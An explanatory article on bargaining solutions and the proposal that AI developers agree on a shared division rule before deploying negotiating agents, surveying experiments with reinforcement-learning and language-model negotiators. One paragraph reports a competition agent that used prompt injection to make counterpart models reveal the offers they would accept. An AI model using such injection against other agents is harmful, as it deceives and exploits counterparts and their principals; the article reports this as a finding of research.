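# Agreeing in advance on a shared bargaining solution among AI developers

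## The problem: separately built agents may divide gains by different rules

A bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, based on everything two parties could achieve together and what each would have if they failed to agree. Mathematicians and economists have proposed several such rules since 1950, and the best-known ones often divide the same gains differently. These differences now matter in practice because AI developers build agents, programs that act for a person or an organisation with little supervision, and these have started to negotiate with one another. Agents from different developers may use different rules for what counts as a fair division, and a deal that would have helped both sides can then fall through. One proposed remedy is for developers to agree on a common rule before they release their agents.

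AI agents have only recently begun to bargain with each other. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with the company's model Claude about what they like to read, and sent an agent to haggle with their colleagues' agents. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get something. All of these agents ran on one company's models. For dealings between models more generally, Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms", according to the same Chinese report. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same story, describes the company asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to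 its client without overriding the other side's interests.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without explicit coordination. Even if each agent is faithful to its principal, the person or organisation it bargains for, the agents can still come into conflict when their principals want different things (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

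### The terms of a bargaining problem

The standard treatment goes back to the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can gain by working together in more than one way. Its examples include trade between two nations, talks between an employer and a union, and two people called Bill and Jack who have no money but can swap a book, a whip, a pen and other small items. Bargaining problems like these are hard because several agreements would benefit both sides, but each side prefers a different one.

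We can write each outcome as a pair of payoffs, the first for side A and the second for side B. A payoff measures how much a side wants an outcome, on a scale where an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of their payoffs. The feasible set is all the pairs of payoffs that the two sides could reach by agreeing. Because the sides can agree to draw lots between two deals, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree. The Pareto frontier is the edge of the feasible set along which neither side can gain without the other losing.

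A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one payoff pair from any feasible set, given a disagreement point. Many of these rules choose the pair that maximises a welfare function, which is a formula that scores payoff pairs. Two examples of welfare functions are the sum of the two payoffs and the smaller of the two.

Nash's theory assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Real agents know much less, even about the people they represent. After a five-minute chat, the agents in Anthropic's book market ranked pairs of books the way their users did 61% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Such ignorance can spoil a deal, but so can a clash between rules for dividing gains, even when both agents know every payoff.

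### One feasible set, four answers

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) uses a bargaining problem in a laboratory experiment that illustrates the difficulty. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the feasible set is the polygon with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (9.9, 2.1), (8.4, 2.9), (6.8, 3.4), (4.1, 4.1) and (0, 5). The experimenters paid their subjects in lottery tickets, each adding one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. Here, A and B are instead agents of two different companies, and the payoffs stand for whatever the companies value.

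A could get at most 10, and B at most 5. The frontier runs from (0, 5) to (10, 0), and the trade-off between their payoffs changes along it. Between (0, 5) and (4.1, 4.1), A gains 4.1 while B loses only 0.9. Between (9.9, 2.1) and (10, 0), A gains only 0.1 while B loses its remaining 2.1.

Four well-known solutions are at four different corners. In the formulas, a and b are the payoffs of A and B, and a₀ and b₀ are their disagreement payoffs, both zero here.

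The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same gain over disagreement. It is the point on the frontier where a − a₀ = b − b₀, which is (4.1, 4.1). This point maximizes the smaller of the two gains, which is why Binmore and colleagues associate it with the philosopher John Rawls.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, so that (a − a₀) / (max a − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (max b − b₀). Starting from (0, 0) with maxima of 10 and 5, A must get twice as much as B. The line from (0, 0) to the unreachable point (10, 5) crosses the frontier at (6.8, 3.4), where each side gets 68% of its maximum.

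The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (a − a₀) × (b − b₀). Roughly, this means moving along the frontier as long as one side's percentage gain is bigger than the other's percentage loss. Going from (6.8, 3.4) to (8.4, 2.9) raises A's payoff by about 24% and lowers B's by about 15%, so the move is worth making. Going on to (9.9, 2.1) would raise A's by 18% and lower B's by 28%, so the solution is (8.4, 2.9).

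The utilitarian solution maximises the sum a + b, regardless of how it is split. The result is (9.9, 2.1), for a total of 12.

| Solution | A gets | B gets | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff | Share of own maximum (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.81 | 4.1 | 41%, 82% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 23.12 | 3.4 | 68%, 68% |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 24.36 | 2.9 | 84%, 58% |
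| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 20.79 | 2.1 | 99%, 42% |

Each solution scores best by its own measure, so the numbers alone give no basis for choosing between them. The solutions also differ in other ways, such as whether they require anyone to compare A's units with B's. But a company will first notice that A's payoff rises down the table while B's falls. A company whose agents are usually in A's position has a reason to find the utilitarian rule persuasive, while one whose agents are usually in B's position has a reason to prefer equal gains.

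The example is extreme because Binmore and colleagues chose the shape of the set to separate the four solutions. In a symmetric problem, where any feasible pair is still feasible when swapped, an equal split satisfies all four rules. Stastny and colleagues therefore say the difficulty arises in asymmetric problems. They call it normative disagreement when developers have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Few real deals are exactly symmetric, but many will be less lopsided than this example, so the rules will give more similar splits.

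### Mismatched demands

Whether a difference in rules does any harm depends on how the two sides reach agreement. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modeled the negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses separately. The simplest game of this kind is the Nash demand game, in which each side names a demand without seeing the other's. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs.

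Suppose A's developer built it to use the Nash solution and B's developer chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A demands its Nash share, 8.4, and B demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 3.4. But when B gets 3.4, A can get at most 6.8, so the demands are not feasible together and both agents get nothing. If the rules are swapped, A demands 6.8 and B demands 2.9, and they reach a deal. It is a poor one, because A could have had 1.6 more without reducing B's share, or B 0.5 more without reducing A's.

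The next table gives the result for every combination of the four rules, with A's payoff first.

| | B egalitarian (demands 4.1) | B Kalai-Smorodinsky (demands 3.4) | B Nash (demands 2.9) | B utilitarian (demands 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A egalitarian (demands 4.1)** | 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1, 3.4 | 4.1, 2.9 | 4.1, 2.1 |
| **A Kalai-Smorodinsky (demands 6.8)** | 0, 0 | 6.8, 3.4 | 6.8, 2.9 | 6.8, 2.1 |
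| **A Nash (demands 8.4)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8.4, 2.9 | 8.4, 2.1 |
| **A utilitarian (demands 9.9)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9.9, 2.1 |

Only the four combinations on the diagonal reach the frontier. In the six below the diagonal, A's rule gives A more than B's rule allows, so the demands are incompatible. In the six above it, both agents ask for too little and value goes unused. If each developer picks the rule that favors its own side, the result is the bottom left corner, where A demands 9.9, B demands 4.1 and neither gets anything.

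If each agent were equally likely to use any of the four rules, independently of the other, the average result would be about 3.97 for A and 1.75 for B. Under a shared rule, A would get at least 4.1 and B at least 2.1. So in this example, each side would do better under the shared rule it likes least than it would on average if the agents' rules were chosen at random.

### Why greater intelligence does not remove the clash

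Even very capable agents may settle on different rules, because there may be no single right rule to work out. Nash derived the product formula from a few conditions that a solution should meet, for example that the two sides should never settle for a deal when another deal is better for both. Kalai and Smorodinsky started from a different list of four conditions and proved that these, too, leave exactly one solution. Both derivations are valid, so an agent could adopt either rule without making an error in reasoning.

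Better prediction does not settle the matter either, because each agent can forecast the other's last demand perfectly and still not know which of them should give way. Suppose A foresees B's demand of 3.4 and lowers its own from 8.4 to 6.8, its best reply. If B likewise foresees A's demand of 8.4 and lowers its own to 2.9, they get the same poor deal as before. If each then notices the slack and makes its best reply to the other's last demand, A goes back up to 8.4, B goes back up to 3.4, and they clash again.

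A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. The pair (8.4, 2.9) is an equilibrium of the demand game. If A asked for more, the demands would no longer fit and A would get nothing, and if A asked for less, it would get less. The same holds for B. But (6.8, 3.4) is also an equilibrium, and Binmore and colleagues note that every point on the frontier is one so long as it leaves neither side worse off than disagreement. When A demands 8.4 and B demands 3.4, each is correctly playing its part in an equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different.

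Nash proposed a way to resolve this problem. Suppose the boundary of the feasible set is slightly uncertain, so that demands just outside it still have some chance of success. Each side must then weigh a slightly larger demand against a slightly larger risk of getting nothing, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria converge to the Nash solution. If the argument were decisive, capable agents might all arrive at (8.4, 2.9) without help from their developers.

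Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that Nash's smoothing argument is not decisive. They replace his smoothing, which affects both sides equally, with one that affects them unequally, and the same reasoning then leads to the point that maximises a weighted product of the payoffs. With weights of 0.36 on A and 0.64 on B, that point in the running example is (6.8, 3.4), the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. Other weights lead to other points on the frontier. Equal weights may well be the fairest choice, but the reason for choosing them would then be fairness rather than stability.

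Agents that can talk before they commit are better placed than the players of a demand game, who each make a single demand without communicating. But Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, doubts that talking is enough. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, he observes that choosing a rule together is itself a bargaining problem, since any rule favours one of the two agents. A gets 8.4 under the Nash solution and 6.8 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so it has as much reason to hold out over the rule as over the deal. Torges allows that advanced agents might look for principles both could accept and settle on those. They may well do so, but that depends on training having produced agents disposed to reason this way, which nothing guarantees.

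B would insist on 3.4, even though the alternative is zero, because an agent that accepts anything better than nothing invites others to offer it next to nothing. A developer may therefore want an agent that walks away from terms below its standard of fairness. Torges adds that such a commitment could also arise without anyone planning it, through competition in training or through imitation of people who behave the same way.

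The harm from a clash varies a great deal. In ordinary commerce, two agents that fail to agree on a price can usually try again, so their failure is less final than the demand game suggests. Torges is concerned with graver cases, where a commitment is irrevocable or the parties have highly destructive weapons, and there may be no second round. The problem may not fade as systems improve. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that once several adaptive agents share an environment, good results depend on their joint behaviour, and no agent can secure them by optimising alone. They think greater capability may even make matters worse, because more capable systems can upset existing arrangements faster.

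The proposal is for developers, or a standards body acting for them, to agree on one bargaining solution or welfare function and build it into their agents before deployment. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) modelled the deployment of agents as a game between their principals and looked for outcomes that are best by a welfare function all of them could accept. Torges listed a shared welfare function among the features that developers might coordinate on. An earlier version of the idea appeared in a 1993 lecture on automated negotiation, which described a hypothetical meeting where engineers from rival computer firms agree on how their agents will strike deals.

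## What happens when agents with different rules meet

In the demand game, agents with incompatible rules get nothing because neither moves from its first demand. Some trained agents behave this way, and they fail much as the theory predicts. The language models behind today's negotiating agents are more flexible. Models from different makers usually reach a deal, although they can take longer than necessary. Some makers' models get much more from these deals than others do.

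### Small agents with fixed rules

Stastny and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their agents were small neural networks that could only play a simple game, so the researchers could choose which welfare function each one would follow.

One game was an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook problem in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The utilitarian solution is Bach, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2, while the egalitarian solution is Stravinsky. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both (3, 1.5), which the players can reach by going to each concert half the time.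 The agents played the game repeatedly, so they could react to each other's earlier choices.

The other game was an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. In the standard version, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The two do best if each collects only its own colour, so they may be tempted to cheat but have no reason to disagree about what cooperation means. In the asymmetric version they can disagree, because there is more than one way to cooperate and each player prefers a different one. A player can also punish the other by waiting, so that neither collects anything and both end up with zero.

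The clearest evidence comes from tit-for-tat agents. The researchers trained each agent to find the joint behaviour that maximises a chosen welfare function. During play, the agent follows its own part of that plan and checks whether the other player is following the rest. If the other player has gained by departing from the plan, the agent keeps that player's reward as low as it can for a while, then cooperates again. Some agents used the sum of the two players' rewards as the welfare function, and others used that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

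The researchers also used LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). During training, a LOLA agent accounts for how changes in its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns next. The researchers give it no welfare function, but different training runs can still settle on different divisions.

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it meets an agent that trained separately, as two companies' agents would. To compare the results, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not favour one welfare function over another. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated

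(w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (highest possible w − w(disagreement))

and kept the largest result. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible by any of the welfare functions, and 0 if it is no better than disagreement by all of them. In Bach or Stravinsky, meeting at either concert scores 1 and missing each other scores 0.

In games with only one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, cross-play scores dropped a little when the agents had the same welfare function and a lot when they had different ones. The tit-for-tat agents had these cross-play scores in the asymmetric Coin Game:

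| | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **First player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First player inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two mixed pairings scored very differently, at 0.12 and 0.92. The demand game suggests a possible explanation. If the utilitarian outcome favours the first player, then each agent in the 0.12 pairing was following the rule that suited itself, while each agent in the 0.92 pairing was following the rule that suited the other. On this reading, as in the demand game, different rules do the most damage when each developer has chosen the rule that is best for its own side.

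Punishment can make a clash worse. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook the other player's pursuit of a different welfare function for cheating. Stastny and colleagues also proved that a clash can end in permanent punishment. Suppose two agents each follow their own welfare function's plan until the other departs from it once, and from then on do whatever hurts the other most. Each does as well as possible with a partner that shares its plan. But if their plans conflict, both eventually start punishing, and from then on neither earns more than the minimum the other can force on it. Agents that could switch between the two welfare functions were less prone to such failures.

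These experiments show what can happen when agents follow rigid rules, but not how often agents would acquire such rules. In Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained on the utilitarian sum learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. The LOLA agents in the asymmetric Coin Game mostly ended up near the egalitarian outcome, so pairing the more utilitarian ones with the others caused little extra failure. Every agent also had a correct model of its counterpart's rewards, which agents from two different companies would usually lack.

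### Language models usually reach a deal

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60, but only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two take turns making offers, usually with written messages, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both earn nothing.

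In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself, and 98.9% of these ended in agreement. Another 1,440 negotiations paired different providers' most capable models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max), and all of these negotiations ended in agreement.

The deals were also fairly efficient. In self-play, the models captured 95.4% of the surplus, the total profit the two sides could have made together. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of the shortfall, and most of the rest came from poor contract terms. However, the three least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side's principal in 19.2% of their self-play negotiations, while the three most capable never did.

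The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers in the same game would take 1.25. To measure the loss from delay, Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which sets how much of a deal's value the agent keeps if the deal comes one round later. At 0.9, each extra round removes a tenth of the remaining value. By this measure, the delay destroyed 21–34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the agents were.

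Liang and Xu describe this calculation as a stress test. The loss in practice depends on how much waiting harms the principal, which may be very little because a round between language models takes seconds. It could be more if, for example, a person has to approve every offer. It is also doubtful that a shared bargaining solution would remove the delay. The figure of 2.98 rounds comes from self-play, where both sides run on the same model, and Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rough heuristics. For instance, sellers that moved first tended to propose a quantity suited to average demand, when they could have made an offer that led the buyer to reveal its type.

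### The split depends on who built the agents

The models differed much more in how they divided the surplus. In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The next table, calculated from Liang and Xu's results, gives the buyer's share for each combination of the three most capable models, with self-play on the diagonal.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
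|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

These mixed pairs reached a deal every time, unlike many of those in the demand game. In five of the six combinations, the split fell between the two models' self-play results, and in the sixth, at 54.3%, it fell just outside them. The models seem to have compromised between their different tendencies, and the difference affected who gained but did not prevent agreement.

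The amounts are large enough to matter to a company. Qwen3-Max kept 21% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro, while Gemini kept 39% when it sold to Qwen. Within each pair of providers, changing which one sold moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Liang and Xu suggest training data, safety tuning and instructions to human raters as possible sources of these tendencies, but their experiment cannot separate them. The results also don't show that any model follows a rule of fairness. They are averages under one set of prompts, and different prompts might produce different averages.

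The agents' discount factors also had a strong effect. In bargaining theory, the more patient side can hold out for more. When the buyer was more patient (a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4), buyers in self-play got 70.9% of the surplus. When the seller was more patient, buyers got 40.2%. Theory predicts a much wider gap, with about 91% for the buyer in the first case and 13% in the second. All nine models thus settled closer to an even split than theory predicts. This shared tendency may be part of why they agree so easily.

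Liang and Xu used four factors to explain the variation in buyers' shares: patience, the level of demand, who made the first offer, and how capable the models were. Together these explained only about 15% of the total variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The provider was not one of the factors. Still, the company that deploys an agent sets its patience in the prompt, so it has a way to change the split even if developers have agreed on a rule.

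Capability also affects how agents split the surplus, at least between models from the same maker. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the surplus when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage for stronger models in a market for real goods. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, with no human involvement in the bargaining, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

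Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned each person's agent to use either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12, but the participants didn't notice them. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. A company whose agents make thousands of deals could detect such a loss by comparing averages, but a person selling one bicycle probably couldn't.

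Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in Project Deal. A much larger competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), did find effects of style. People from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played a round-robin tournament. The project produced more than 180,000 negotiations over such things as a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed.

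Agents with warm, empathetic instructions reached deals more often than cold ones, but they claimed less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an account of the project for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that aggressive agents sometimes got good terms but were more likely to cause an impasse. This is a milder form of the demand game's trade-off between getting better terms and risking no deal.

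One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection (putting instructions in a message for another model to obey) to make its counterparts reveal the offers they were prepared to make. A shared rule of division would not prevent this kind of loss, because prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, whatever rule the model applies.

### Why some language models fail to agree

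Several experiments in 2026 had far lower agreement rates than Liang and Xu's. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), in which language models bargained as driving agents, looks most like a clash of demands. Of 1,080 trials, 330 ended without agreement. Pairs told to be fair generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents were told to be aggressive. Conflict escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of the successful ones.

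These agents also agreed less often when traffic was equally dense on both sides than when it was unequal, although symmetric problems might seem easier. Perhaps unequal traffic gave both agents a reason to favour the same side. If so, an asymmetry can help agents agree when it leads them both to the same answer.

Other failures have little to do with fairness. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), agents of different organisations agreed in fewer than 7% of negotiations in all the main conditions. The task was hard, and the agents had their reasoning switched off. The researchers classed an impasse as a failure of search if the agents had missed a deal that would have suited both. A shared rule for choosing among feasible deals is of little use to agents that can't find one.

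*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) tested four model families in simulated negotiations. With the models' built-in reasoning switched on, all 135 runs ended without agreement. Under the same protocol, 141 of 180 runs ended in a negotiated agreement when the agents had an extra component called a ledger. Without the ledger, agents from every family failed in the same way, so differences between makers cannot explain the failure.

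Measurement errors can also make agents look less cooperative than they are. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), an automatic check counted three failures in 30 free-form negotiations. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two of the three were agreements the check had missed, in one case because the agent never used the word "ACCEPT". The success rate was therefore about 97%, not 90%.

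None of these failures clearly comes from two developers' models using different rules for dividing gains. The driving agents come closest, but the less successful pairs differed in having been instructed to be aggressive. So far, the evidence that incompatible rules cause breakdown comes from the small agents of 2021, whose developers had fixed the rules in advance.

### What firmer agents might change

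Language models may agree so readily because they don't apply any firm rule to the payoffs. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. An agent that used the Nash solution, or another bargaining solution, would base the agreement on what each side valued and ignore the opening offers, because they do not appear in the formula.

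This flexibility may not last. A company whose agents keep only 21% of the surplus as sellers has an obvious reason to make them firmer, which it could do through instructions, further training or a fixed minimum share. Whether this benefits the company depends on how many of the agents on the other side are also firm.

In the running example from the first section, suppose A's developer can build a firm agent that always demands the Nash share of 8.4, and B's developer can build one that always demands the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 3.4. Each can also build a flexible agent that gives way to a firm one. Two flexible agents draw lots between (8.4, 2.9) and (6.8, 3.4), for an average of (7.6, 3.15), and two firm agents get nothing. Compared with a flexible A, a firm A gets 0.8 more against a flexible B and 6.8 less against a firm B. A therefore does better on average by being firm as long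 as fewer than about 10.5% of the B agents it meets are firm. For B, the limit is about 7.9% of the A agents it meets.

When nearly all agents are flexible, as they seem to be now, each developer gains by making its own agents firmer, but this incentive disappears once firm agents become common enough. If firmness settled at these two limits, two firm agents would meet in only about 0.8% of negotiations, and the total damage would stay small.

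The result is worse when the rules are further apart. If A's firm agents demand the utilitarian 9.9, B's demand the egalitarian 4.1, and the other assumptions stay the same, the limits rise to about 41% of B agents and 32% of A agents. Two firm agents would then meet in about 13% of negotiations. Real developers may not adjust this precisely, and a firm agent may be able to recognise another and back down. But the calculation shows why today's high agreement rates are weak evidence about the future, since high agreement rates make firmness more attractive.

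Firm bargaining need not prevent deals if the parties can keep trying. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips over nine turns. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made modest proposals that other language models usually accepted. Another type of agent estimated the other players' valuations and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. These more demanding agents were often rejected, yet groups of them reached 74–80% of the highest possible total gain. In the medium-difficulty version, language models reached 62% and humans 59%. Rejection did the demanding agents little harm, because they had more turns to try again and learned about the others' valuations from each refusal. However, Qian and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different types.

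A failure rate of about 1% hardly matters in ordinary commerce, but it would be far too high in the graver conflicts that Torges worries about, even if agents stayed as flexible as they are now. Experiments with chairs, used bicycles and supply contracts are also a poor guide to how agents would bargain in such conflicts, particularly as their principals might well instruct them not to give way.

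## What the agreement would have to contain

A bargaining solution is a formula, and two agents that use the same one can still clash if they put different numbers into it. Developers would therefore have to agree on the inputs as well as the solution. They would also have to decide how much of each agent's design is set by the agreement and what counts as breaking it.

### A standards meeting imagined in 1993

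In the 1993 lecture on automated negotiation, designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meet to decide how their companies' handheld assistants will schedule meetings with one another. One designer wants agents to reach agreement quickly, even if the agreements are not the best possible. The designer from IBM cares most that no agent can manipulate another. A third wants the highest average payoff across all agents.

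The lecture offered five criteria for comparing their proposals. A standard is efficient if it leads to deals on the Pareto frontier, and stable if no company gains by building an agent that departs from it. It is simple if agents need little computation and few messages, distributed if no central authority has to make the decisions, and symmetric if no agent has a special role. These criteria don't determine how the gains are divided. All four solutions in the running example are efficient and use formulas that treat A and B alike, yet A's payoff ranges from 4.1 to 9.9.

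The imagined designers fix a protocol, the rules for what agents may offer and how they conclude a deal. Each company still chooses its own agent's strategy, but a good protocol can make the best strategy obvious. Suppose a phone asks three carriers to bid for a long-distance call that would cost them 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to bid just below what it expects from its rivals. If it guesses wrong and bids 21, it can lose the call to the carrier whose cost is 20. But if the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid, no carrier can gain by bidding anything other than its true cost. The cheapest carrier then wins and the caller pays 20 cents a minute, 2 cents more than the winner's cost.

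A shared bargaining solution fixes the outcome instead. If two agents know all the payoffs and have agreed on the Nash solution, they can calculate the Nash point and go straight to it, or each can start from its favourite deal and make concessions until they arrive there. The result is the same, so the developers could treat the choice between these protocols as an engineering decision. But agreeing on a protocol doesn't necessarily fix the outcome. For example, two developers can both accept the rules of the Nash demand game and still build agents that clash. The protocol matters more when payoffs are private, because an agent may then gain by misreporting them, as some of the lecture's examples showed.

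### How much of each agent to fix

In Clifton's model of deployment, each developer chooses a learning algorithm, which fully specifies how its agent turns everything it observes into actions. The developer's payoff is what it gets in the long run when its algorithm interacts with the others. Clifton wants the algorithms to score high on the shared welfare function and to be in equilibrium, so that no developer would have gained by deploying a different one.

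The developers would have to agree on more than a welfare function, because many different sets of algorithms can maximise the same function. In the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both players might accept (3, 1.5) as the fair result and plan to alternate between the two concerts. If one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, they will go to different concerts every time.

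Clifton describes three levels of coordination that could solve this problem. Developers could build a single joint agent, which would leave no bargaining to do. They could keep separate agents but design them together so that each plays its part in the same equilibrium. Or they could agree only on procedures for the highest-stakes encounters, such as those that might escalate into destructive conflict, and otherwise design their agents as they like. The procedures would include a welfare function for judging proposals, a response to agents that reject the fairest proposal, and a method for forming shared beliefs.

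In the comments on Clifton's post, one reader objected that developers who could match their agents exactly would no longer have this problem. Another replied that developers can probably agree in advance on how to handle far fewer situations than their agents will face. If so, developers can't match their agents exactly, and a procedure that works in unforeseen situations is more useful than a long list of agreed answers.

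Even a procedure is of little use unless developers can get their agents to follow it. Torges doubts that they can directly set an agent's decision rule or beliefs with current machine learning, because these may exist only implicitly in what the agent has learned. Developers may have to agree on things they do control, such as the rewards and environments they use in training. Torges lists four candidates:

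- a welfare function for the agents to maximise together, with a policy for identifying and punishing defections
- a procedure for resolving high-stakes negotiations
- common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's bargaining during training
- written guidelines for agents that take instructions in ordinary language

Instructions to trainers give developers the least control. They affect an agent only through what it learns, and Torges notes that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible rules when they start from different random settings. Written guidelines suit today's negotiating agents, which are language models, and rival companies could share them at almost no cost. But a guideline to "divide the gains fairly" would leave each model to apply its own idea of fairness, which is the problem the standard is meant to solve. The guideline would have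 to name a specific bargaining solution and explain how to apply it.

### The items of a complete standard

Two agents that apply the same solution need to start from the same list of options. Suppose both agents in the running example use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but B's developer has ruled out every deal that gives A more than 8.4, perhaps because those deals involve sharing customer data. A still counts those deals, so it takes 10 as its maximum and demands 6.8. B takes 8.4 as A's maximum and demands about 3.6. If B gets 3.6, A can get only about 6, so the demands are incompatible and both agents get nothing.

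Developers would also have to decide whether agents may draw lots. The 1993 lecture considered agents that divide up a set of errands. A handful of errands can be split in only a limited number of ways, but if a weighted coin decides which agent does them all, the agents can choose any expected division between the two extremes. Torges mentions a procedure called collaborative game specification for encounters that no one has foreseen. Both agents report how they understand the situation, and an agreed method combines their reports into one model, to which they apply the agreed solution.

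The agreement would also have to specify how to measure payoffs. Suppose B's developer switches to units half as large, which doubles all of B's numbers but leaves A's numbers and the available deals unchanged. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still choose the same deals, but the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions do not. Measured in the old units, the egalitarian solution moves from the deal worth (4.1, 4.1) to the one worth (6.8, 3.4), which is worse for B, and the utilitarian solution moves from (9.9, 2.1) to (8.4, 2.9), which is better for B.

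Developers who want either of those solutions therefore need a common unit. Money is the obvious choice for a supply contract, but it is harder to use for a dispute over safety or territory. Cosentino and colleagues instead measured each agent's payoff on a scale from 0 for its walk-away point to 1 for its ideal outcome. On this scale, equal payoffs mean equal fractions of each side's maximum gain, so the egalitarian solution becomes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Choosing a scale can thus amount to choosing a solution, and developers may argue about the scale just as much.

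The agents also need to use the same disagreement point. Suppose both use the Nash solution and A has an outside offer worth 4. The Nash solution measured from (4, 0) is about (8.92, 2.62), so A demands 8.92. If B doesn't believe the offer exists, it still measures from (0, 0) and demands 2.9. These demands are incompatible, so the deal fails, leaving A with its outside offer and B with nothing.

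Some disagreement points are easy for both sides to check. The errand-running agents in the 1993 lecture do their own errands if they can't agree, and each measures its gain as the distance it saves. In a serious conflict, though, the two sides may also harm each other if they fail to agree. Clifton describes a player that demands a larger share because it can hurt the other side more than the other side can hurt it. A standard that includes such harm in the disagreement point rewards developers for building dangerous agents, but a developer whose agent has this advantage may see little reason to sign a standard that leaves the harm out.

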